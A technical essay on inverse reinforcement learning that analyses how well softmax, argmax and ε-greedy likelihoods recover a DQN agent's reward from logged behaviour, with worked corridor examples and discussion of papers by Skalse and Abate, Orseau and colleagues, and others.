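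More data is enough to decide between A and B because most walks favour A so strongly, but that is specific to this example. We can add a third reward, C, with no prize anywhere. Its costs at corridor steps are the same as A's, but at the door step going up is free and every other action costs 0.05. Up is therefore the best action there under C, and the agent takes it once in 80 visits.

With β = 43.4, C nevertheless fits the agent's behaviour at the door better than the true reward, A. Under C, the usual move, right, has a probability of only 0.085, and the average log-likelihood per visit is −2.44 nats. Under A, right has a probability close to 1, but each time the agent goes through the door, the log-likelihood falls by 434 nats, which brings the average down to −5.56. C's average is about 3.1 nats per visit higher, so unlimited data would make the observer certain of the wrong reward.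 Fitting β separately to each reward doesn't prevent this. With 20 corridor steps per door step, C's log-likelihood is still higher by about 2.5 nats per walk.

When no candidate reproduces the behaviour, the fit favours the one with the highest average log-likelihood, whose optimal policies may be wrong. Skalse and Abate state that their robustness results carry over when the observer considers only a subset of rewards. But their definition requires that some reward *in the subset* reproduce the agent's policy, a condition the claim as stated overlooks. Restricting the set can remove the only rewards that do, as happens with A, B and C.

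This matters in practice because observers usually restrict the rewards they consider to a list of possible goals, or to rewards that are linear in a few features. A reward with a free parameter for every action in every state would take far more data to fit. To benefit from Theorem 3.1, the observer would have to include rewards under which going through the door is a minor mistake, even after ruling them out on other grounds, because the guarantee depends on allowing the model to be wrong about the size of the mistake.

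Ties can also break the theorem's conditions. Suppose again that both exits of the five-cell corridor give a reward of 10, and that the agent always breaks the tie in cell 3 by going right. The softmax fit gives left a gap of 4.34/β, which makes right look like the only good move. An observer who copies the inferred optimal policy loses no reward, since going right is optimal, but never learns that the left exit gives a reward too.

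The longer article by Skalse and Abate suggests that when an agent's tie-breaking rule is unknown, a model should count as robust only if it is robust to every rule the agent might use. By that standard, the softmax model is not robust to ε-greedy agents in general, because the agent may break ties by a fixed rule, as a DQN in effect does.

### How far the inferred reward is from the true one

Theorem 3.2 shows that the ranking of policies is wrong for some rewards, but not by how much. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between the inferred reward and the true one.

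Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards with a STARC metric (for "standardised reward comparison"), because the Euclidean distance between two lists of rewards doesn't reflect how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by a million moves it a long way without changing its ranking, and a very small reward is close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order. To compute the metric, they first replace each reward with the shortest one that differs from it only by shaping and redistribution between outcomes. This removes everything that doesn't affect the ranking, except scale. They then divide each result by its length to remove scale, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two standardised rewards. The distance ranges from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 1, for opposite rewards.

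The distance limits how much an observer can lose by trusting the inferred reward. If the observer switches to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward, the loss in true reward, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. If the distance is large, some switch of this kind must cause a large loss.

If the agent faces the same choice repeatedly, the door step is small enough to work through by hand. Shaping then adds the same constant to every action, so the first step amounts to subtracting the mean.

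1. The true rewards for right, up, left and down are 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −10. Subtracting the mean gives 2.55, 2.45, 2.45 and −7.45.
2. The softmax fit with β = 43.4 infers 0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. Subtracting the mean gives 0.075, −0.025, −0.025 and −0.025.
3. After scaling both to length 1, half the distance between them is about 0.57.

Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as very large, but right is the best action under both rewards. Reward C, under which up is best, is only slightly further from the true reward, at 0.58. The metric compares the rankings of all policies, so a reward that identifies the best action correctly can score almost as badly as one that doesn't.

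The exploration rate doesn't affect the distance, because changing ε only rescales the inferred gaps. For a single choice among four actions, 0.58 is about the largest distance possible. The maximum occurs when three actions are nearly equally good and the fourth is far worse, as at the door. It rises with the number of actions, reaching 0.69 for the 18 actions of a full Atari joystick. The distance is 0 if all wrong actions are equally bad.

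These figures follow from a general condition in the conference paper by Skalse and Abate. For a given tolerance, the softmax model is good enough if and only if the agent behaves like a softmax agent whose reward is within that distance of the true one. An ε-greedy agent behaves like a softmax agent that considers all mistakes equally bad, so the error is the distance between that reward and its own. (The paper also has a formula for how far a reward may move within a small tolerance. It is too strict by a factor of about two, and the longer article has the correct version.)

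### Small errors in the policy, discount and dynamics

Skalse and Abate prove that when a model turns rewards into policies continuously, as the softmax does, small errors in the estimated action probabilities can cause large errors in the inferred reward. A real observer will make such small errors because it estimates the probabilities from a finite log. Suppose one of four boxes holds either a prize of 0.01 or a penalty of 0.01. With β = 1, a softmax agent chooses that box with probability 0.252 if it holds the prize and 0.248 if it holds the penalty. The two rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1, but an observer would need a very long log to distinguish them. Shrinking the prize and penalty brings the policies arbitrarily close together without changing the distance between the rewards.

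The longer article concedes that the proof depends on rewards close to zero, which few agents are likely to have. Requiring the reward to have a minimum length doesn't solve the problem, though. The conference paper's theorem still applies when the observer considers only rewards of a fixed length, since a long reward may consist almost entirely of shaping terms that don't affect behaviour. The observer would have to assume that the choice of action makes a real difference.

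An ε-greedy agent avoids this difficulty. It takes the box with the prize 77 times as often as any other, however small the prize, and it avoids the box with the penalty except when exploring, however small the penalty. Its choices therefore make even a tiny preference easy to detect, although they don't show how large a penalty is.

Errors in β are harmless. However, Skalse and Abate show that the softmax model cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if the observer's discount differs at all from the agent's, or if the observer has any of the transition probabilities wrong. These results also apply to the optimal-agent and causal entropy models.

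Shaping explains the result for the discount. Suppose the agent's discount is 0.99 and its reward includes a shaping term with Φ = 1,000 in one cell. The agent gets 990 for entering that cell and loses 1,000 on leaving it. At its own discount these amounts cancel, so they don't affect its behaviour. For an observer who assumes a discount of 0.98, they would cancel only if the reward for entering were 980. The difference of 10 is as large as the prize in the corridor. Redistributing reward between outcomes causes the same problem when the observer's dynamics are wrong. If an action leads to either of two cells with equal probability, a reward of 1,000 for reaching one and −1,000 for reaching the other cancel out. If the true probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, they add 20 on average.

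These worst cases depend on large rewards almost cancelling, and an observer can exclude many of them. If the candidate rewards are all for a single transition, such as entering one particular exit, the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal, and Skalse and Abate note that the softmax model may then tolerate a wrong discount. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) also report somewhat more encouraging results from experiments with models of human irrationality. They found that a wrong model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves.

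An observer who fits a softmax to an ε-greedy agent can protect against an error in the discount by considering only a short list of plausible goals. But the list may exclude every reward that reproduces the agent's behaviour, and then the guarantee of Theorem 3.1 no longer applies. For a DQN, the observer can usually read the discount from the configuration file and doesn't need that protection.

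## What goes wrong when the agent never randomises

A DQN with ε set to 0 and frozen weights is an *argmax agent*: it takes the action with the highest learned value every time it visits a state and gives every other action probability zero. The usual likelihoods all fit such an agent badly. No finite β maximises the softmax likelihood, and a likelihood that allows no mistakes gives the whole log probability zero if it contains a single suboptimal action. The agent makes no random mistakes, but if its learned values rank the wrong action highest in some state, it repeats that error on every visit, and an observer who treats the steps as independent will count each repetition as new evidence.

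### No finite β fits best

If an argmax agent ranks its actions correctly, the mean gap in its log is zero. The softmax predicts a positive one at every finite β, so no finite β can match the log and the likelihood keeps rising with β. For N visits to an ordinary corridor step, where the three wrong actions each have a gap of 0.1, the log-likelihood is

−N ln(1 + 3 exp(−0.1β)).

With 100 visits, this is −139 nats at β = 0, −3.8 at β = 43.4 and −0.01 at β = 100.

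Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. With two actions, the softmax *is* a logistic regression, with the difference in Q-values as the only measurement and β as its weight. *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models* (Albert and Anderson, 1984) studies when the best weights are finite. They are not finite under *complete separation*, where some set of weights puts every observation in its correct group (definition quoted in UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression*). Scaling those weights up makes every correct prediction more confident, so no finite weights maximise the likelihood. For an argmax agent that ranks its actions correctly, any positive β separates the data.

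An observer who fits the reward itself often fixes β at 1, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The rewards then grow without limit instead of β. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that, in this situation, gradient descent makes the length of the weight vector grow like the logarithm of the number of updates, while its direction approaches the *maximum-margin* solution. That solution makes the smallest margin of any correct prediction as large as possible for weights of a given length. Gradient descent approaches it because each prediction's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the predictions with the smallest margins soon supply almost all of the gradient.

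Suppose an agent can take one coin or nothing in one state, and two gems or nothing in another, and it always takes the coin and the gems. We can infer only that coins and gems both have positive value. The maximum-margin reward makes a coin worth twice as much as a gem, because this makes the reward gap between the options the same in both states. If the second state had offered ten gems, a coin would be worth ten times as much as a gem. The inferred exchange rate depends on the sizes of the offers, not on how much the agent values coins relative to gems.

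The inferred reward also depends on the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues stress that their result is specific to gradient descent and that an adaptive method such as Adam changes the direction. Two observers with the same log and the same likelihood could therefore report different rewards. Convergence is also slow. After t updates, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction typically falls only as 1/log t, so the loss can appear to have converged while the ratio of coins to gems is still changing.

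The theorem covers choices among several actions if the Q-values are linear in the reward weights, as they are for single choices like these. Over several steps, changing the weights can change which later action is best, so the Q-values are no longer linear. The theorem also doesn't cover observers who represent the reward with a neural network, although *Position* (2026) credits Lyu and Li (2020) with extending it to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor.

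### A prior only hides the problem

Putting a prior on β keeps the estimate finite. An exponential prior with mean 10 subtracts β/10 from the log-likelihood. At the corridor step, the most probable β is then

β = 10 ln(3(N − 1)),

which is about 33 after 10 visits, 57 after 100 and 80 after 1,000. But if the observer knows that the agent never randomises, the visits after the first carry no information. The agent was always going to make the same choice. The estimate comes from the length of the log and the prior's mean, and making either of them ten times as large adds about 23 to β.

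This causes errors when the observer applies the same β to other states. At the end of the longer corridor, going through the one-way door is worth 10 less than going right. With β estimated from 10 visits, the softmax makes the door 330 nats less likely than going right. With β estimated from 1,000 visits, the difference is 800 nats, although the observer has learned nothing more about how reliable the agent is at the door.

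A prior on the rewards has a similar weakness. Each repetition of the log adds to the likelihood and leaves the prior unchanged, so the prior's relative weight shrinks towards zero. Soudry and colleagues cite Rosset and colleagues (2004), who showed that a fit with vanishing regularisation also approaches a maximum-margin solution. So after enough repeated visits, an observer with a Gaussian prior infers the same arbitrary exchange rate between coins and gems.

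A softmax observer can still identify the best action. The guarantee that it finds the right optimal policies (Theorem 3.1) requires the agent to take every action with positive probability. Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as merely improbable, so the guarantee should hold without this requirement. That seems right for an agent that ranks its actions correctly and has no ties. It doesn't help the observer infer how much better one action is than another, because the prior and the length of the log determine how improbable the missing actions look.

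### A likelihood that allows no mistakes

An observer who knows that the agent is deterministic could drop β and assign probability 1 to the greedy action and 0 to the others, splitting the probability evenly between tied greedy actions. This *hard argmax likelihood* is correct if the agent's learned values rank the actions correctly and the log has no errors. Repeated visits then do no harm, because each one multiplies the likelihood by 1.

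Suppose a log of 10,000 executed steps contains one sticky action, at a corner where the agent chose to turn. Under the true reward that step has probability zero, so the whole log does too, and no later evidence can change that. The divergence between data and model, Σ p ln(p/q), is infinite whenever the data's probability p is positive where the model's probability q is zero. A reward that explains 9,999 of the 10,000 steps therefore scores no better than one that explains none. If the model had given each wrong action a probability of even one in a million, the true reward would have lost about 14 nats over the entire log.

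Some other reward may still give the logged actions a nonzero probability, but it can be useless. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it rules none of them out. With four actions, it gives the 10,000 logged actions a probability of 4^−10,000. That is a log-likelihood of about −13,900 nats, which is still higher than the minus infinity of any reward that rules out a logged action.

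Methods that return every reward consistent with the behaviour are fragile in the same way. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this *feasible reward set* for an optimal agent. Any action that the agent plays must be optimal, so its gap must be zero, while an action that it never plays may have any gap. They point out that the set depends only on which actions the agent plays, not on their probabilities. If the observer treats even one sticky step as the agent's choice, the gap of the repeated move is therefore forced to zero. They also bound how far the feasible set can shift when the observer misjudges the agent's behaviour, and an action wrongly marked as played has the same effect on this bound however rarely it occurred. With ten steps left in the episode, one such action raises the bound to 1.8, when the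 largest possible distance between two rewards in their setting is 2.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a clean log of optimal behaviour, correctly modelled, never determines how the reward ranks all policies. It determines which policies are optimal only if the agent sometimes takes each of the optimal actions, and an agent that always breaks ties the same way takes only one of them.

If an agent never takes certain actions, its behaviour can also hide facts about the environment. An observer who doesn't already know where the door leads won't find out by watching an agent that always goes right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, but the bounds require knowing the outcomes of every decision in the old one. They acknowledge that this requirement rules out data from fully deterministic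 policies, but suggest that it may be reasonable if the agent explores before settling on a course of action. For a DQN, the training log can supply the missing outcomes.

### Errors that repeat

So far, the agent's learned values have ranked the actions correctly. Suppose instead that in one state they rank *up* above *right*, although *up* is worse by 0.1. The agent then goes *up* on every visit.

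Suppose a rival reward is identical to the true one except that it swaps the Q-values of these two actions in this state. At β = 43.4, each visit favours the rival by 43.4 × 0.1 = 4.34 nats of log-likelihood, or about 434 nats over 100 visits. An ε-greedy likelihood with ε = 0.05 doesn't help, because each visit then favours the rival by ln 77, which is also about 4.34 nats.

Both likelihoods multiply the probabilities of the steps, which assumes the steps are independent given the reward. That is correct for an agent that draws its mistakes afresh at each step. But an argmax agent's steps are independent only given its *policy*, and all 100 occurrences of the error in the log come from a single error that training produced in that policy.

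An argmax agent can also get stuck in the state where it errs. Suppose a corridor has no moving floor and the prize is at its right end. The agent goes right through 20 cells, reaches one where its learned values favour up, and bumps into the ceiling for the remaining 980 steps. With no randomness in the agent or the environment, it can never leave that cell. If the rival reward is for touching the ceiling in any cell, the agent's first 20 moves are wrong under the rival and the other 980 are right. The ε-greedy likelihood with ε = 0.05 therefore favours the rival over the true reward by 960 × 4.34, or about 4,170 nats, even though the agent passed up 20 chances to touch the ceiling.

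### Counting each state once

The simplest remedy is to count each state once, however often the agent visits it. In the stuck agent's log, 20 states then favour the prize and one favours the ceiling, so the prize leads by about 83 nats. Metelli and colleagues remark that frequency is irrelevant for an optimal agent, which supports this rule. The rule applies equally to an agent that is consistently wrong. The observer still needs a likelihood that allows some errors, because otherwise the one bad state would rule out the true reward.

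A reward for touching the ceiling only in the last cell is harder to rule out, because it explains every step. Counting each state once leaves it 4.34 nats ahead of the true reward, a lead that a prior favouring simpler goals can overcome. Counting every step would increase the lead to 4,257 nats, which is too large for any reasonable prior to overcome.

Counting each state only once discards a lot of evidence if the agent does randomise. An ε-greedy agent that goes right on 96 of 100 visits to a state gives much stronger evidence than one that goes right on its only visit, but this rule treats them alike. The rule also assumes that errors in different states are independent, which is false for a neural network because one error can extend over many similar screens. Someone observing an Atari agent who counts each slightly different screen as a new state will therefore still count some errors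 many times.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) suggests a smaller change for models of people, letting β vary from state to state. In a state where the agent always errs, β can then fall to 0 without affecting the fit elsewhere. At β = 0, the softmax gives each wrong move a probability of a quarter. For the error with a gap of 0.1, this reduces the rival's lead over 100 visits from 434 nats to 139, but the lead still grows with every visit.

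### Drawing the error once per state

A more careful version of the same idea assumes that training adds an error to each action's true Q-value once, and that the agent then always takes the action with the highest total. If the errors are Gumbel draws with scale 1/β, this is the random utility model, with its softmax probabilities, except that the draw happens once per state instead of once per visit.

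This version can also include exploration. Write n for the number of actions, N for the number of visits to a state, and N_a for the number of times the agent took action a there. The probability of the choices in that state is

Σ_a P_β(a | s, R) × (1 − ε + ε/n)^(N_a) × (ε/n)^(N − N_a),

where P_β is the softmax. Each term supposes that a is the action the agent ranks first and treats every other choice as exploration. Suppose the agent goes up 96 times, right twice, and left and down once each. A plain ε-greedy likelihood with ε = 0.05 favours the rival that swaps up and right by 94 × 4.34, or about 408 nats. With the error drawn once, the lead is 4.34 nats. The 100 visits establish beyond doubt that the agent ranks up first, and the reward then has to account for a single ranking.

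Drawing the error once keeps the softmax's sensible assumption that an agent is more likely to confuse two nearly equal actions than to rank a disastrous one first. It also lets β measure how accurate a deterministic agent's learned values are. β still diverges if the agent ranks the actions correctly in every state, and the prior above still gives a β of about 57 after 100 correct choices. But the increase in β is justified if those choices come from 100 different states, because the agent had 100 chances to go wrong.

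The observer must, however, assume a distribution for the errors. Gumbel errors that are independent across actions and states make the formula easy to compute, but a DQN's errors are not guaranteed to be Gumbel or independent. Modelling how errors spread between similar states would require knowing which states the network treats as similar, and the sum would no longer separate into one factor per state.

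### Modelling whole policies

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) addresses repeated errors in people. Its example is a commuter who takes route A four days in a row although route B is better. A softmax model given the commuter's reward still confidently predicts B on the fifth day, because it treats each choice as independent of the earlier ones.

They apply the softmax to policies instead of actions:

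P(π) ∝ μ(π) exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, and μ(π) is the weight that π has before the reward comes in. The commuter draws a policy once and keeps it, so four days on route A make a fifth likely. Laidlaw and Dragan build μ from a separate random draw of the action probabilities in each state, with a setting that favours policies that nearly always do the same thing there.

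In tests on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup, the ordinary softmax model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing in all three kitchens. The policy model did almost as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although it learned only from the current episode, which lasted less than three minutes. This is good evidence that people's mistakes persist. A frozen network is even more consistent, so the policy model should suit it at least as well.

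Laidlaw and Dragan's experiments predicted behaviour from a known reward. They expect their model to improve reward inference too, but leave that to future work. One obstacle is the normalising constant, which is the sum of exp(β J(π)) over all policies. They can ignore it when the reward is known, but an observer comparing rewards can't, because it differs from one reward to the next. Even if every policy were deterministic, 20 states with four actions each would give about a trillion policies. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution by training a neural network to generate policies, and an observer would have to do something similar for every candidate reward.

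The model also penalises a policy for all the return it loses. In the stuck agent's last cell, going up has a small action gap because its Q-value assumes the agent will go right on the next step. A policy that always goes up there never reaches the prize. With a prize of 10, no discounting and β = 43.4, this policy is 434 nats less likely than the optimal one. Such a large penalty may be reasonable for a person, who would probably try something else after a few bumps. For a DQN, drawing the error once per state looks more realistic, since its errors come from estimates of single actions.

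### Deterministic policies and goal-directedness

An infinite β does no harm if the observer only wants to know how well a reward predicts the agent's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the causal entropy model in this way. They choose the β at which the model best predicts the agent, and score the agent by how much the model improves on a uniform guess:

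score = max_β E[Σ_t (ln π_β(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/n))].

Here π_β is the softmax over soft Q-values, and the sum runs over the decisions in an episode. The paper's first example is a mouse that can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 nats. If it always goes towards the cheese, the best β is infinite, but the score is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The algorithm raises β step by step and never reaches infinity, but the score converges.

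β may also be minus infinity, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. In general, a deterministic policy gets the maximum score of ln n per decision if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Ties lower the score. The entropy model spreads its probability evenly over tied actions, so an agent that always picks the same one of two equally good actions out of four scores ln 2 for that decision instead of ln 4. In a grid world with a cliff, the score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to three. They interpret this as weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation, since more policies succeed when the goal is easy.

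Determinism alone is not evidence of a goal. If the reward may depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score, because one can always define a reward for exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the reward depend only on chosen outcomes, such as the agent's position, and they accept that the score depends heavily on which outcomes they choose. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder (2025)* argues that their definition has conceptual and technical problems and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

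They also scored ε-greedy policies in the cliff world. With ε = 0.1, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, compared with 37.8 for the optimal policy. Exploration makes an agent harder to predict, but with four actions, a model that matched this agent's probabilities exactly would lose only about a quarter of the maximum score. When they used a neural network to find the reward, the score fell by about a quarter, from 34.3 to 26.1. Most of the drop for the true reward therefore seems to come from the softmax's poor fit to an agent that occasionally steps off a cliff.

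## Using an ε-greedy likelihood

An observer who knows that an agent is ε-greedy can put the agent's own rule into the likelihood. The rest of the Bayesian calculation stays the same. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, another model of the agent just means another likelihood function. The procedure is:

1. For each candidate reward, solve for the optimal Q-values and list the best action or actions in every state in the log.
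2. Count the *matches*, where the agent took one of the best actions, and the *deviations*, where it took any other.
3. Turn the two counts into a likelihood.

If there are n actions, every state has a single best one and the observer knows ε, a log with K matches and D deviations has the log-likelihood

K ln(1 − ε + ε/n) + D ln(ε/n).

In the 21-step corridor history, only the last step, through the one-way door, is a deviation under goal A, the agent's real goal. Under goal B, with the prize behind the door, that step is a match, but 10 of the 20 moves to the right are deviations. With ε = 0.05, the log-likelihood is −5.1 nats under A and −44.2 nats under B. Each deviation lowers the log-likelihood by ln 77, or 4.34 nats, relative to a match. The step through the door therefore favours B by only 4.34 nats, and A leads overall by 39.1 nats because it has nine fewer deviations. The softmax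 with β = 43.4 put B ahead by 391 nats.

A wrong ε wouldn't change which of the two goals has the higher likelihood. When every candidate has one best action per state, the candidate with fewer deviations has the higher likelihood at any ε below 1. A's lead would be 53.9 nats at ε = 0.01 and 25.5 at ε = 0.2, so an error in ε only makes the observer overconfident or underconfident.

### When the exploration rate is unknown

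Orseau and colleagues handle an unknown exploration rate by averaging the likelihood over all its possible values. We can write η for their version of ε, the total probability of all non-best actions. If m of the n actions tie for best, each of them has probability (1 − η)/m and each other action has probability η/(n − m). The divisors don't depend on η, so with a uniform prior on η the only integral left is

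∫₀¹ (1 − η)^K η^D dη = K! D! / (K + D + 1)!.

With one best action per state and T = K + D steps, the likelihood becomes

1 / [(T + 1) × C(T, D) × (n − 1)^D],

where C(T, D) is the number of ways to choose which D of the T steps are deviations. Each factor has a simple reading. The uniform prior makes every number of deviations from 0 to T equally probable, every arrangement of them is equally probable too, and each deviation picks one of n − 1 wrong actions.

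This is why Orseau and colleagues depart from the standard rule. Under that rule a match has probability (1 − ε)/m + ε/n, and a product of such sums doesn't reduce to a single integral of this kind. The two conventions are interchangeable when every state has one best action, but not when some states have ties. With four actions and ε = 0.05, a standard agent deviates on 3.75% of visits to a state with one best action and on 2.5% of visits to a state with two, so no single η is right for both. (Where all n actions tie, their formula gives probabilities that add up to 1 − η. The observer should give such a step probability 1/n and leave it out of both counts.)

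For the corridor history, the likelihood under A is 1/(22 × 21 × 3), a log-likelihood of −7.2 nats. Under B the log-likelihood is −26.9 nats, so A leads by 19.6 nats, half its lead when ε was known. The lead shrinks because the uniform prior over ε lets the observer suppose that an agent pursuing B deviates nearly half the time. Even so, the history's log-likelihood is only 2.3 nats higher under B than under a uniformly random agent.

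An observer who expects a low exploration rate can use a beta prior on η with density proportional to (1 − η)^18, which has a mean of 0.05. This prior keeps the closed form and raises A's lead to 26.5 nats.

The uniform prior also allows η to exceed (n − 1)/n, where the agent takes the best action less often than chance, as if it were avoiding its goal. With two actions, the formula gives a log with no deviations the same likelihood as a log with only deviations, so the observer can't tell a goal from its opposite. Capping η at (n − 1)/n, which corresponds to a standard ε of 1, fixes this. The integral is then an incomplete beta function, which standard statistics packages can compute.

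### Agents and devices in a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues derived the closed form to test whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than simple reactions do. In their experiment, a triangle moves in four directions among walls and four coloured balloons. The *agent* explanation averages the likelihood above over four goals, one for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching it. The *device* explanation predicts each move only from the previous move and the kind of cell straight ahead. That gives 24 situations, each with its own action probabilities to estimate. Each explanation has a prior probability of one half.

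The log-likelihoods, in nats, were:

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | −83.5 | −72.0 |
| Towards magenta, then to green | −64.5 | −92.1 |
| The same, with goal switching allowed | −64.5 | −30.3 |
| In circles for 25 steps | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Along the walls | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| 100 random moves | −141.6 | −144.1 |

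The likelihood still works when the agent makes many errors. On the 66-step path, the agent wasted 30 steps, but its goal still explains the path better than the device or a uniform guess (log-likelihood −91.5) does.

On the random path, the device explanation gets a posterior probability of 92%, even though a uniform guess, with a log-likelihood of −138.6, predicts the moves better than either explanation. Comparing the candidates only with one another favors one of them even when they all predict badly, so the observer should add a uniformly random agent to the list.

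On the path that changes direction, a single fixed goal fits worse than the device by 27.7 nats. Orseau and colleagues therefore add a *switching prior*, under which the agent keeps its current goal after t steps with probability t/(t + 1) and may otherwise change it. If the agent never switches, this prior lowers the path's log-probability by at most ln(t + 1) nats in total, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. Each switch lowers it by roughly ln(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of goals. On this path, allowing switches improves the fit by 61.8 nats.

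The switching prior didn't work well with the closed form, so they averaged over 50 evenly spaced values of η instead. This grid is too coarse for a DQN, because the lowest value above zero is about 0.02, while an agent with four actions and ε = 0.01 deviates with a probability of only 0.0075 per step. A grid with more values near zero would work better.

### Objections to the agent model

The experiments work partly because Orseau and colleagues picked the four goals by hand. If the observer allows every possible reward function, the prior has to give little weight to those that simply reward the logged actions. For the general case, they suggest a weight of 2^−ℓ for a reward function that takes ℓ bits to describe. When they also penalize devices for computing time, they suggest 2^−2ℓ instead, because agents aren't penalized for planning and might otherwise always be favored over devices.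 The factor of two looks ad hoc, since nothing in the argument singles it out, and the heavier penalty also counts against real goals that are complicated.

A reward that is the same everywhere is less of a problem. The likelihood divides the greedy probability equally among tied actions, so this reward predicts no better than chance. On the corridor history it scores −29.1 nats, about 22 below A.

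A more serious objection is that agents can pursue a goal badly without erring at random. An average chess player playing a grandmaster is trying to win, but loses by misjudging positions rather than by occasionally moving at random. Similarly, the ε-greedy model accounts for a DQN's exploratory steps, but not for the errors it repeats each time it returns to a state because its learned values are wrong.

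*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether empirical tests can separate agents from non-agents even in principle, since the same system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many ways. That matters less to someone who already knows that the system learned from a reward and only wants to know which one. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) draw reward functions at random instead of picking goals by hand, then train a classifier to distinguish near-optimal policies for those rewards from random policies. The classifier relied most on whether a policy stays put in some states. It scores how goal-directed a policy is but doesn't identify the goal.

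### What Melo and Lopes proved and measured

*Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013) uses the same kind of likelihood, which assigns one probability to each best action in a state and a smaller one to each other action. In this setting, the observer chooses a state, asks the agent what it would do there and gets a noisy answer.

For a finite list of candidates with one best action per state, they prove that the chance of settling on a wrong candidate goes to zero, provided the observer doesn't underestimate the noise. If the observer overestimates it, and the candidates' best actions don't vary too irregularly from state to state, this chance is at most N(1 − λ)^t after t questions, where N is the number of candidates. The number of questions needed therefore grows with the logarithm of N. For example, with 500 candidates and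 four actions, if the observer assumes that each wrong action has probability 0.02 when the true value is 0.0125, the bound gives 99% confidence after about 118 questions at best.

The need to overestimate the noise comes from the proof, which tracks the *expected* odds against the true reward. With an exactly correct likelihood, the odds fall towards zero in almost every run, but a few very unlucky runs keep the average from falling. Melo and Lopes used the exact noise level in their experiments, and the method still worked.

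Those experiments used 500 candidate rewards, and the simulated answers came from the best actions 90% of the time. The method needed about 10 questions to single out the reward in a driving simulation with 16,875 states, and about 20 in a maze with 900. The maze may have been harder because its reward was the sparsest, so many candidates had the same best moves in most states. These results show how few observations can be enough when the model is right, but they don't test a wrong model, because the simulated answers followed the assumed noise and the true reward was always among the candidates.

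An observer with only a log can't choose the states, but one who has the trained network can place it in any state.

In states with ties, Melo and Lopes instead give the *whole set* of best actions a probability such as 0.9, without dividing it among them. A constant reward can then score best, because it makes every action count as a match. On the corridor history, it would beat A by ln 9, or 2.2 nats. Melo and Lopes avoided this in their experiments by using only candidate rewards about as sparse as the true one. They also concede that their bounds can become empty when there are ties. Dividing the probability equally among the tied actions, as Orseau and colleagues do, is safer.

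### The counts ignore the size of a mistake

The likelihood depends only on which actions are best, so it can't show how bad the others are. A door with a penalty of 10 and a door with a penalty of 1,000 give the same counts. A cleverer formula wouldn't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that anything computed from an intermediate object is at least as ambiguous about the reward as that object. The lists of best actions and ε are enough to compute everything an ε-greedy agent does, so two rewards with the same lists produce the same behaviour.

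The observer can learn about reward magnitudes only where they change which action is best. Suppose the agent can take one coin or some number of gems. If it usually takes the coin over three gems but four gems over the coin, a coin is worth between three and four gems. With two actions and ε = 0.05, a single choice gives odds of 39 to 1 about which option is better.

The corridor has no such trade-off for the door. To find out how bad the door is, the observer would need a state where the agent has to give something up to avoid it, perhaps in another environment. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Amin and colleagues (2017) and Cao and colleagues (2021) in which combining behaviour from several tasks made the reward less ambiguous.

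### Searching over rewards is harder

If the reward has adjustable weights, small changes to them usually don't change which actions are best, so the likelihood is constant over whole regions of weights and jumps at their borders. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) works out one such region for a small grid of white and shaded cells. The policy in its example is optimal exactly when the reward for white cells is zero or negative and the penalty for a shaded cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one. Penalty ratios of 3 and 300 therefore give the same likelihood. A log that covers only part of the grid can leave an even wider region. From one of the example's demonstrations, we can infer only that shaded cells are no better than white ones.

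Gradient ascent on the likelihood can't search such a surface because the gradient is zero inside each region. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, had the same difficulty when they assumed an optimal expert. They replaced the greedy choice with a softmax so that the action probabilities would change smoothly with the reward, then adjusted the reward until those probabilities were close to the expert's. They used the softmax as a computational aid, not as a model of the expert's errors. An observer could likewise use a softmax to find promising rewards, then rank them by their counts.

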